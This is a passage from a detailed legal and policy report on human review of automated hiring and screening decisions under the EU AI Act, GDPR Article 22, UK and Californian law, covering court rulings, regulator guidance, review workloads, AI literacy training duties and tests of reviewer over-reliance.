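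Reviewers have to look for more than inaccuracy, because Article 14 aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* uses hiring to show why this is difficult. The provider may have built one interpretation of fairness into its system, and the Act doesn't make clear whether the deployer's reviewers must accept it. Suppose a hiring system performs exactly as its provider promised but marks applicants down for career breaks, which more women than men have taken. A recruiter who checks only whether the score follows the provider's criteria will find nothing wrong. The employer needs to tell its recruiters that they may also question the criteria themselves, since discrimination law binds the employer whatever the provider thinks is fair.

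### Two people for biometric identification

The Act sets a minimum number of reviewers for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which can be used to compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match from such a system unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover checks that only confirm a person is who they claim to be, such as when unlocking a phone.

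EU or national law can lift the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum on the ground that two checks would be disproportionate. Wrong matches can have the worst consequences in these fields, so the exception could remove much of the rule's value. According to a recital, the two people may come from different organisations, one may be the system's operator, and automatic log entries can be enough to record their checks. The word "separately" suggests that the second person should also compare the images, not just countersign the first person's conclusion.

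For CV screening, one recruiter per recommendation can be enough unless the instructions require more.

### When a human decision still counts as automated

Article 26(2) won't apply to the invented employer until December 2027 at the earliest, but the GDPR has applied a similar test since 2018. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A recital gives the example of online recruitment without human intervention. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, explains that the article is worded as an individual right but operates as a general prohibition. Article 22 exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the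 person can demand human intervention afterwards, give their view and contest the decision.

The prohibition does not apply if the eight recruiters really make the decisions. If they only confirm the AI's recommendations, the employer may be making thousands of automated rejections a year and needs one of the exceptions. Breaches of Article 22 of the GDPR carry fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This ceiling is higher than the one for Article 26 of the AI Act.

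The European data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2018 on what counts as human involvement. AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a note from the Spanish authority, quotes the main passage, under which an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying automatically generated profiles without influencing the result does not count as human involvement.

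Under the same guidelines, automated decisions might sometimes be necessary for entering into a contract. The guidelines give the example of a business that receives tens of thousands of applications for one popular position and may find it impossible to identify suitable candidates without an automated first sift. The invented employer would find this harder to argue, because its 10,000 applications are spread over a year and many vacancies.

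In the *SCHUFA* judgment of 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a credit score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that an applicant would repay a loan and passed it to a bank, which refused the loan. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, because there would otherwise be a gap in the applicant's legal protection. According to the referring German court, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores.

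The judgment concerned two separate companies, each responsible for its own processing, whereas a screening vendor usually processes applications on the employer's behalf. The "draws strongly" test is still a problem for an employer whose recruiters almost never overrule the score. If the system makes 1,000 wrong recommendations a year and recruiters overrule only ten, they are probably drawing strongly on it. A low number of overrides would be less suspicious if the system were nearly always right.

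### The Uber and Ola rulings

Job titles and procedures won't help an organisation that can't show what its reviewers did. Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud, and said that a specialist team in Kraków had investigated the cases and made the decisions. The district court in Amsterdam accepted that account in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it on 4 April 2023, finding that Uber had not shown that the team's involvement was much more than a symbolic act.

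On the same day, the court found that the ride-hailing company Ola made automated decisions when it used fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles for drivers. Ola had to give the drivers information about how these worked.

The two Uber judgments differ even though the company had a human team in both. The appeal court wanted evidence of what that team contributed. An employer in the same position would need to show what the recruiter looked at when rejecting a particular applicant and why they agreed with the system. Override records can be part of that evidence, but they don't cover cases where the recruiter agreed.

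### Enforcement in 2025

In August 2025 the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) wrote to the country's tax administration about more than 100 tools that select tax returns and taxpayers for extra attention. The explanation attached to the letter, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), reports that the tax administration claimed human intervention for over three quarters of the tools, had none for almost 15%, and did not know about the rest. The authority still told the tax administration to examine whether the claimed intervention was meaningful, and asked for a plan by 1 December 2025.

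The explanation also says that time pressure or an unclear system can prevent an employee from contributing meaningfully, so the decision may count as "solely automated" after all. This is probably its most important point for employers, because it links an ordinary staffing decision to a legal prohibition. In the letter, the Belastingdienst (the tax administration) listed the lack of meaningful intervention, or of evidence for it, among three serious concerns. The authority imposed no fine at that stage.

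In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 after automated decisions rejected credit card applications from people with good credit records. The fine was for failing to explain the rejections properly when customers asked, so the case gives little guidance on how much review is enough. In February 2025, the Court of Justice had ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to them in an automated decision.

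Few applicants can start such a case. Levitina points out that an organisation may not tell people about the automated step if it believes its human review takes it outside Article 22, which leaves those people with almost no way to detect a breach. The duty in Article 26 of the AI Act to tell people about high-risk systems should make breaches easier to detect once it applies.

### What regulators expect of reviewers and employers

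The most detailed guidance comes from the Dutch authority, which consulted on Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) in March 2025. Respondents included government bodies, companies, trade associations and academics, and the authority published a summary of their replies in May, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). According to the press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the final version of 23 July covers people, technology and design, process, and governance, as the draft did.

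The Dutch Data Protection Authority presents its whitepaper on meaningful human intervention as practical help, and the draft says that it is not a checklist. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* overstates the final version's legal force by describing it as mandating clear interfaces and requiring manageable workloads. But the authority cited the whitepaper in the letter to the tax administration about two weeks after publication, so Dutch organisations would be unwise to treat it as optional. This applies to a growing number of employers, as Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) reports a strong increase in AI use by both recruiters and applicants.

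According to the draft, competent reviewers understand both the decision and the system. One of its questions is whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm. A recruiter who has only hired office staff might fail that test for nursing vacancies, however well they understand the software. Reviewers also need a general idea of how the system reaches its results, because otherwise they have to redo the whole assessment to judge them. If nobody has both kinds of knowledge, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests a team in which recruiters work with colleagues who understand the system. Training has to fill any remaining gaps, and the draft cites an Austrian ruling that reviewers need training and instruction so that they don't accept an algorithm's results uncritically.

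Reviewers may have formal authority to change a result but be unable or reluctant to use it in practice. In one of the draft's examples, a manager sees at once that monitoring software has linked a poor-performance alert to the wrong employee, but nobody has shown the manager how to change it. In a real case, staff at Polish job centres could correct the category that a profiling system gave to an unemployed person, but they rarely did. Their handbook said that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* adds excessive workloads and unclear guidelines to the reasons reviewers may not use their authority.

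An employer that records every override but no acceptances could unintentionally create the same incentive. Asking recruiters for a short reason either way would be fairer. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that reviewers should not be punished for mistakes they make when overriding the algorithm, though the organisation must still be able to assess the quality of their work. This balance is difficult in practice, and according to the draft, monitoring can itself discourage staff from questioning a system.

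The draft treats support mainly as care for reviewers' wellbeing, such as confidential advisers, help from colleagues and shared responsibility for hard decisions. In a recruitment department, support would also include practical help, such as a contact at the vendor who answers questions before the vacancy closes.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, is more sceptical about what reviewers can achieve. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) rejects several assumptions, including that systems will hand over unusual cases to people, that automation does not influence human judgement, and that people and machines together work better than either alone. The paper stresses that it offers no legal interpretation.

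The report uses the British school grades of 2020 to illustrate the assumption that humans have the authority to decide. The exams regulator, Ofqual, standardised grades with an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower results than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The invented employer would repeat this arrangement if its recruiters could comment on recommendations but not change them.

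Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises deployers to presume that the decision is automated and apply effective oversight. This goes further than the wording of Article 22, but it is a sensible way to plan. An employer that designs its process as if the software were deciding will look for ways to catch the software's mistakes, instead of treating the recruiter's signature as a sufficient check.

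In May 2026 the supervisor turned the report into a self-assessment tool, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. Its first part applies to any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect people, and its second to systems with operators who can intervene. The second part asks whether:

- the reviewer's task description expressly says that they may override the system;
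- reviewers can halt the whole system if they suspect a systemic problem, without risk of reprisal;
- each reviewer has a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks while reviewing;
- reviewers doing high-stakes or emotionally demanding work have periods to recover;
- the organisation records and analyses all overrides.

The first part covers governance, training, explanations, appeals and what happens after a failure, and asks for a second independent reviewer in high-stakes cases. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions and says it is not a formal compliance test. Some items would be expensive for a private employer. Eight recruiters who also have to interview candidates and advertise vacancies can't review all day, but they could reserve two hours each morning for it.

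Few organisations seem to document oversight at this level of detail. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that companies tend to offer an organisational chart as their evidence for Article 26(2). A chart doesn't show whether the person named has ever read the instructions or has time to open the files.

### Human involvement in UK and Californian law

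The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Scoring applicants is profiling, so a British employer would need to pay particular attention to what its recruiters add to the score.

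California's privacy agency defines human involvement in more detail. Its regulations on automated decision-making technology cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

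| Law | What makes the human involvement count | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, with the 2018 guidelines | Authority and competence to change the decision, and consideration of all relevant data | The decision is prohibited unless an exception applies |
| UK GDPR, as amended | "Meaningful" involvement, taking account of profiling | The decision is generally allowed, with safeguards such as human review on request; stricter rules protect sensitive data |
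| California's privacy regulations | Knowledge of the output, analysis of it and other relevant information, and authority to change the decision | The business owes notice, access to information and, with exceptions, an opt-out |

A recruiter who reads the whole application, understands the score and can reject it would probably satisfy the Californian, European and British tests. A recruiter who sees only the recommendation would fail the Californian test because they have not analysed the other relevant information, and would very likely fail the European test for the same reason. It is harder to predict whether they would pass the British test because the statute doesn't define "meaningful".

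Adding a capable reviewer doesn't exempt a Californian employer from every rule. Separate state regulations on employment discrimination, in force since October 2025, also cover systems that only help a person decide. The AI Act likewise covers CV-screening systems used this way.

### How much time a review needs

None of these laws sets a minimum time per case, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says there is no ideal amount of time because it depends on the context. Some workloads are plainly impossible, such as the AEPD's example of a person who has to oversee decisions on 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long, which means reading 21 pages a minute.

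The invented employer's choice is less obvious. Spending six minutes on each of its 10,000 applications takes 1,000 hours a year, or 125 hours for each of the eight recruiters. Spending one minute on each takes 167 hours, or about 21 per recruiter. The difference of 833 hours is roughly half a full-time job, so a finance director will ask what the longer reviews achieve.

Suppose a typical application is a two-page CV of 800 words. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a recruiter needs nearly three and a half minutes to read it once. In a six-minute review, that leaves about two and a half minutes to compare the CV with the job requirements, look at the system's reasons and explain the decision in a sentence. The recruiter could find the nurse's registration number that the system misread and might notice that two employment dates clash. They probably couldn't also look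 up the registration, read a long covering letter or phone the applicant about a gap.

In one minute, the recruiter can read less than a third of the CV, even if they do nothing else. They might spot the registration number if they know that the system misreads such numbers and look straight for it. They won't find a clash between a job on the first page and one on the second. One minute is enough to check for one known weakness, but a recruiter who has read 30% of the file has not considered all the relevant data, so relying on that review under Article 22 would be risky.

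Averages also hide busy periods. If 1,500 applications arrive in one week in September, six-minute reviews take almost 19 hours of each recruiter's week. Without extra staff or a later deadline, the recruiters will speed up even though nobody decided they should.

The employer can save some time by reviewing recommended invitations more quickly than rejections, because interviewers can still catch a wrong invitation. If the system recommends 8,000 rejections and 2,000 invitations, spending six minutes on each rejection and one on each invitation takes 833 hours. Spending six minutes on every recommendation takes 1,000 hours. With 1,000 errors to find, that is at least one hour of review for each error corrected. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many errors the recruiters catch.

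### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human input. Green argues that all of these approaches depend on people judging an algorithm's output and correcting its mistakes, which the evidence suggests they can't do reliably.

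On that premise, an oversight rule can do more harm than having no rule. It gives an agency a reason to adopt a system that would otherwise look too inaccurate or unfair to use, because a human will supposedly catch the errors. When errors get through, the human can then be blamed for them. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports the same concern from a 2024 event where Green and another researcher, Ben Wagner, spoke. Staff can be blamed for harm caused by the decision to deploy an algorithm or by its poor design, and their intervention then covers up a faulty process without fixing it.

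Green would therefore require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it.

The invented employer's system gets one recommendation in ten wrong. The vendor could answer that the recruiters make the final decision, and the employer could buy the system on that basis and allow them one minute per recommendation. A rejected nurse's complaint would then end with a warning to the recruiter who clicked "confirm".

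One reply is that, under the AI Act, oversight does not excuse a bad system. Providers of high-risk systems also have duties on risk management, data quality and accuracy, and must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. The EDPS likewise says that a system should not go into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly. By that standard, the employer should ask whether 1,000 corrections a year is already too many. This reply is weaker for systems sold before December 2027, because their providers may be exempt from the design duties for years.

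Another reply draws on Reuben Binns, a computer scientist whom Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites. He has argued that human judgement serves individual justice, since a person can respond to the particular case while an algorithm treats people according to general patterns. A recruiter may be poor at predicting which of 10,000 applicants will perform best and still be right that a two-year career gap means little when the covering letter explains an illness. Green's evidence is mostly about correcting predictions, so it doesn't fully answer this argument. But recruiters need time to read covering letters if they are to make such judgements.

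Levitina proposes regulating reviewers more thoroughly by having organisations include them in impact assessments, with requirements for their qualifications and a review of their performance. The proposal accepts Green's point that the mere presence of a human proves nothing, but it keeps human review and tries to improve it. It is also closer to what a private employer can do, since no public body would vote on the employer's recruitment software.

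The law partly protects the recruiter from blame. Article 26 and the GDPR place their duties on the employer, and an authority would fine the company, but neither stops the company from disciplining the recruiter afterwards. The EDPS asks organisations to look for root causes after a failure instead of a scapegoat. That is good advice, but it leaves the recruiter dependent on the employer's goodwill.

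Green's premise is empirical, so much of this dispute turns on what reviewers do when a system is biased.

### Whether professionals correct a discriminatory system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

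First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. As a stand-in for job performance, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The researchers then trained models to predict the results. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. For hiring, this reduced accuracy from 91% to 85%, though the researchers had no separate test set and warn that they may have overestimated how well the models generalise.

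Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. The researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to work without AI, 474 to use the fair system and 477 to use the generic one. Those with AI saw a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers told them whether their system took gender and nationality into account and that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed, so they had a reason to choose well.

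They followed the fair system no more often than the discriminatory one, and didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always accepting the recommendation.

The recommendations still changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic system they discriminated against women. The generic system also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices to the same extent in all three groups.

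Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment supports their conclusion that human oversight may not prevent discriminatory outcomes. The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab (2025), adds that oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. That is harder to establish from this experiment, because it compares people using AI with people working alone, not with the AI working alone. Since the professionals followed the generic system so loosely, they probably reduced its preference for men to some degree, and they would have reduced its accuracy too.

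The setting was also artificial. Nobody's career depended on the result, adding numbers is a crude substitute for a job, and the professionals saw six characteristics instead of a CV. They could not find a misread registration number or an explanation for a career break, where a recruiter might do better than the software. The experiment is therefore better evidence about bias than about factual errors. It does support Green's argument on discrimination, because the professionals were experienced and had been explicitly warned about the system.

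In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the participants described their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted more guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. An employer that wants recruiters to correct a biased system therefore has to say so in its rules. The invented employer could tell them to override whenever the file shows a required qualification that the system missed, or when a low score is based on a career break irrelevant to the job. It could also rule out overrides based on whether a candidate would "fit in", since a recruiter's own preferences are most likely to affect that judgement.

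## What staff training the law requires

Rules on when to override a recommendation are of little use to a recruiter who doesn't know where the system tends to go wrong. The AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the AI Act and, for reviewers of high-risk systems, Article 26(2) require the employer to address this gap in knowledge. In July 2026 legislators loosened Article 4 but left Article 26(2) unchanged.

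### The two versions of Article 4

The 2024 version required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" in employees and in others using AI on their behalf. Under the current version, they must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" of the same people. The European Parliament and Council added that this does not oblige providers and deployers to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Under both versions, the measures must take account of what staff already know, where the system is used and whom it affects.

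The 2024 version of Article 4 already required only measures and best efforts, so an employer did not automatically breach it if one recruiter learned nothing. *EU AI Act Article 4*, a guide for freelancers (Clemens, 2026), repeats the view that a duty to achieve a result has become a duty to make an effort, which overstates the change. The main change is that an authority can no longer ask whether the recruiters knew enough for their work. It now has to ask whether the employer's measures were a reasonable way to teach them.

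Suppose all eight recruiters in the invented example watch an hour-long general video about AI, and half of them still can't explain what the screening scores mean. That outcome would have counted against the employer under the old wording, but under the new wording the authority would have to argue that a general video was the wrong measure for people who screen job applicants. It would have a fair case, because the measures must still fit the context.

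### The legislators' reasons

The European Parliament and Council explain the change in recital 8. Stakeholders' experience suggested that strict obligations to ensure a sufficient level of literacy would not suit every type of provider and deployer, and data indicated that such obligations added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller companies. The recital gives no figures for that burden, but it is plausible. Nobody had defined "sufficient", so a company of ten people could not tell whether it needed to buy a course. Clemens describes a training industry that formed around this gap.

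Recital 8 calls literacy a priority "regardless of regulatory obligations" just before it introduces one, because it keeps text the Commission wrote to justify a different measure. In November 2025 the Commission proposed removing the duty from organisations and instead having the Commission and member states encourage them to train their staff. The Council's draft kept that approach, but Parliament wanted to keep a duty on providers and deployers, as industriAll Europe, a trade union federation, noted. The compromise kept a weaker duty, together with much of the argument for abolishing it. A table of the negotiating positions from May 2026, available from vbw, a Bavarian business association, sets out the successive drafts.

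The Commission had also objected to a "one-size-fits-all solution", although the 2024 version already required organisations to adapt their measures to their staff. The legislators dropped the Commission's phrase, and their final complaint about strictness describes the 2024 version more fairly.

### The case against the change

Much of the criticism addressed the Commission's original proposal. EDPB and EDPS (2026), a joint opinion by the EU's two data protection bodies, recommended keeping the duty on organisations and said that any new task for the Commission or member states should complement it. Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* warned that workers and unions would lose a legal basis for demanding training. The final text meets the data protection bodies' objection and part of Social Europe's. Unions can still point to a duty, but can no longer argue that their members' training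 falls short of a required level.

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine digital and human rights groups, argues that the new wording in the final compromise may be less direct and harder to enforce. The groups also argue that poorly trained staff will be less able to challenge AI outputs in areas such as welfare allocation and predictive policing. They compare these staff to safety-critical professionals, whom nobody would ask to operate complex systems without proper training.

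Many welfare and policing systems are high-risk, so Article 26(2) will also cover their reviewers. That will eventually weaken EDRi's objection, but until 2 December 2027, Article 4 is the AI Act's only general training duty for people who review such systems. Where an old system is exempt from the high-risk rules, Article 4 could remain the only one for years. The invented employer's recruiters are already reviewing rejections, and for now the Act requires only that their employer support their learning.

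### Why the standard for reviewers has not dropped

The sentence about not guaranteeing any level of literacy begins with the words "This obligation", so it limits only Article 4. Under Article 26(2), an employer may appoint only reviewers who have the necessary competence and training, so a good effort to train a reviewer is not enough if the reviewer remains incompetent.

For example, one of the eight recruiters might attend a good course on the screening system and still misread its scores. The employer would probably have complied with Article 4, but once Article 26(2) applies, it would have to retrain the recruiter or give the reviews to someone else.

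Recital 91 of the original Act supports this reading, because it includes "an adequate level of AI literacy" in the competence that reviewers need. A required level therefore still applies to reviewers, even though Article 4 no longer sets one.

During the negotiations, the Council wanted a recital to confirm that other training duties, such as the one in Article 26(2), would continue to apply. The final recital 8 leaves this out, but the omission doesn't remove those duties, because a recital can't amend an article. The confirmation had also become less necessary once the legislators decided to keep a duty in Article 4.

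BDA (2026), the German employers' federation, did not expect the standard to fall either, writing that the oversight duty for high-risk systems "would in any event remain in place". According to *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, one aim of the original proposal was to avoid overlap with the competence rules for high-risk systems.

### Official guidance on content, records and certificates

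The most detailed EU guidance on Article 4 is the European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a page of questions and answers from 2025. At a minimum, an organisation should:

- give staff a general understanding of AI, including which systems the organisation uses and what their dangers are;
- consider whether it is a provider or a deployer;
- consider the risks of its particular systems and what staff need to know about them;
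- build its training on those answers, allowing for differences in what people already know.

The Commission does not require a certificate, an AI officer or a test of employees' knowledge, and it accepts an internal record of training and other guidance. It warns that asking staff to read the instructions for use might be "ineffective and insufficient", so the hypothetical employer can't rely on emailing the vendor's PDF to its recruiters. Contractors need the same skills as employees doing the same task.

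According to Clemens, the Commission updated these answers on 27 July 2026, the day the new wording took effect. In the passages Clemens quotes from the update, the Commission still requires no certificate and accepts an internal record. An employer that planned its training around the 2025 version can therefore keep most of its plan, but older statements that Article 4 requires a "sufficient level" no longer apply.

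The European Commission's *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices* also announces more than 40 examples of what organisations do, including formal courses, workshops and peer learning. The Commission collected them in two surveys, the second from April to June 2025, so they predate the new wording. Copying an example does not create a presumption of compliance, and the Commission checks entries only for transparency and reliability. Scilife, which sells quality-management software to life-science companies, filtered the repository for health and social work and found no entries.

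The amended Article 4 requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply. It also requires the European AI Board, in which the member states are represented, to adopt recommendations. It sets no deadline for either. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), a notice from a German course provider, reported on 28 July 2026 that the Board had yet to draw up its recommendations. The recommendations will be addressed to the Commission and member states, so they will probably affect employers only through national advice and free courses.

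National authorities have been able to enforce Article 4 since 2 August 2026. In Germany, the federal network regulator (Bundesnetzagentur) is responsible for enforcement, and its paper *AI literacy* already uses the article's new wording. The paper recommends recording what each measure covered, how long it took and who attended, then checking whether it met its goals. These records could matter in court as well as in an inspection, because the regulator considers that a lack of AI literacy can breach a duty of care, particularly if someone suffers harm.

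### What the employer's staff need to learn

The law lets the employer decide how much each person needs to know. In *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026) suggest dividing staff by what they do with AI, regardless of seniority or technical background. Everyone learns the basics, people who need AI for their jobs also learn how their own tools fail, and those who oversee high-risk systems learn to recognise malfunctions and bias and to intervene. The framework has no legal force, but it fits the two duties well.

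| Staff of the invented employer | Under Article 4 now | Under Article 26(2), once it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Office staff who use a chatbot | Know which tools the employer allows, that outputs can be false, and what data they must not enter | Nothing |
| Eight recruiters | Training on the screening system, its known errors and the applicants it affects | Actual competence to interpret, question and override its recommendations |
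| Recruitment manager | Enough knowledge of the system to direct its use | The same competence as the recruiters if the manager reviews cases; for a manager who can halt the system, the ability to recognise when to do so |

For most office staff, a short session and a page of rules should be enough. The Commission's example is a company whose employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text. These employees should be told about risks such as hallucination, when a chatbot produces something false that sounds convincing. Article 4 doesn't cover a receptionist who never uses an AI system, although Velasco and colleagues would include everyone in the basic tier. Including the receptionist takes little effort and saves the employer from tracking who has started using a chatbot since the last session.

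The recruiters need far more, and the EDPS checklist on human intervention is a good source for a syllabus. Its training items are:

- mandatory initial training on what the system can and can't do, including how it might fail;
- exercises based on known failures and the lessons from them;
- ethical decision-making;
- cognitive biases, including automation bias;
- a session or refresher on oversight for top management.

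Recruiters at the invented employer could work through a known failure, such as the application in which the system misread the nurse's registration number. They could find the number themselves and record why they overrode the rejection. The EDPS also warns that an update can make earlier training obsolete. If the vendor replaces the model that scores candidates, recruiters may keep looking for an error the system no longer makes and miss a new one.

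Many corporate courses would not cover this. Velasco and colleagues argue that such training mostly aims to make people productive by teaching them to get good output from a tool, while the law's purpose is to ensure they notice when that output is misleading. A recruiter can be very good at prompting a chatbot and not know that the screening software marks candidates down for career breaks.

Article 26(2) does not apply to a manager who only allocates work and reads monthly reports, but that manager still influences the reviews by deciding how many cases a recruiter has to finish in a morning. It would make sense to teach them how long a proper review takes. A manager who can halt screening is part of the oversight arrangements and needs to recognise when a run of strange results justifies stopping.

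Article 4 requires no test, but an employer would probably struggle to show that its reviewers are competent under Article 26(2) without some form of assessment, because an attendance list proves only that they attended. According to a legal commentary for HR departments on Mondaq, written about the old Article 4, role-based training followed by a short, documented test is appropriate in most cases. Velasco and colleagues recommend a documented assessment for people who oversee high-risk systems, repeated every year or when the system changes. They advise against certificates for now, because nobody has a validated way to measure whether workplace training improves understanding.

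Training also takes much less time than the reviews. Half a day a year for each of the eight recruiters comes to 32 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for six-minute reviews of all 10,000 applications.

### Training duties outside the EU

No other jurisdiction has a general duty like Article 4, according to Velasco and colleagues. In the United States, a 2025 executive order promotes AI literacy through schools, teacher training and apprenticeships but does not require employers to take part. Under the voluntary risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, personnel should receive risk training relevant to their duties. The United Kingdom aims to train 10 million workers by 2030 and offers free courses with a government-backed digital badge. China has concentrated on schools, and Beijing enrolled about 1.8 million pupils in compulsory AI lessons.

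Some governments set stricter training rules for their own staff. In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which replaced a 2024 version and requires federal agencies to ensure that people who operate "high-impact" AI have enough training to interpret its output and manage its risks. Unlike Article 26(2), the memorandum also calls for periodic training specific to the product.

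Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, is more precise still, with training requirements for each of four levels of likely impact. The lowest level has none. At the second, staff need documentation on how the system is designed and works. At the third, they must also complete training courses. At the fourth, the courses recur and the department needs a way to verify completion. The AI Act sets no interval for retraining reviewers, so an EU employer could use this scheme to decide how often to do it.

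South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that offer high-impact AI to have people manage and supervise it. This requirement is closer to the EU AI Act's oversight rules than to its Article 4.

### How many staff have had training

Scilife reports results from two surveys of workers by EU bodies. In a 2025 survey by the Joint Research Centre, 30% of workers across the EU used AI in their jobs. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, found that only 15% of workers in 11 member states had done any education or training to build their AI skills in the previous year.

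The two figures describe different workforces, as Scilife points out. If they described the same one, at most half of the people using AI would have had training that year, though some may have had it earlier. Other estimates of AI use are lower. Velasco and colleagues cite a European Commission survey in which nearly a quarter of European workers used AI for work tasks. There is probably a gap between use and training, but these surveys can't establish its size.

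Employers' plans are more ambitious. In the World Economic Forum's 2025 survey, also cited by Velasco and colleagues, 77% of employers said they planned to retrain or further train staff to work alongside AI. That survey asked employers what they intended to do, whereas Cedefop asked workers what they had done. Neither figure shows how much of the training covers checking outputs.

Radical Compliance's *Keeping Humans in the AI Loop* cites a KPMG survey in which two-thirds of employees said they relied on AI output without evaluating it. KPMG sells advice on managing AI risks, so it has a commercial interest in a worrying result. The answers also cover AI use at work in general, including cases where skipping the check does no harm, such as accepting a suggested email subject line unread. A recruiter's answer would not show how many of the 1,000 wrong recommendations get through, because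 people can't report errors they failed to notice.

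## Measuring how often staff accept wrong outputs

Recruiters can't report the errors they miss, so the employer has to test them on cases whose right answers it already knows. In a seeded-error test, some of these cases come with a deliberately wrong AI output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar suggestion, that organisations periodically test employees or use "reliance drills".

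The first test should come before any training. If a trained team accepts 40% of wrong outputs, that figure alone doesn't show whether the course helped, did nothing or made things worse.

### The two rates

The test produces two figures:

- The over-reliance rate is the number of wrong outputs accepted, divided by all wrong outputs.
- The under-reliance rate is the number of right outputs rejected, divided by all right outputs.

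A reviewer who accepts everything has an over-reliance rate of 100% and an under-reliance rate of 0%. A reviewer who rejects everything has the opposite rates, so neither rate is much use alone. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, warn that a test that scores only caught errors rewards reviewers for being suspicious. They work for an institute that is developing a commercial test of AI skills, but that does not weaken the warning.

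The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept. If reviewers judge 200 cases, of which 20 have wrong outputs, and accept 12 of those 20, their rate is 60%. An easy mistake is to divide the 12 by all 200 cases, which gives 6%. That figure looks reassuring mostly because the AI is rarely wrong.

The over-reliance rate also doesn't show why reviewers went wrong. Some files are hard, and a recruiter might have misjudged them even without AI. To separate those errors from automation bias, the employer could have other recruiters judge the same 20 files unaided. If they got eight wrong, the AI would account for roughly four of the 12 accepted errors. An employer that only wants to know how many errors get through can skip this step.

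### What agreement, trust scores and quizzes miss

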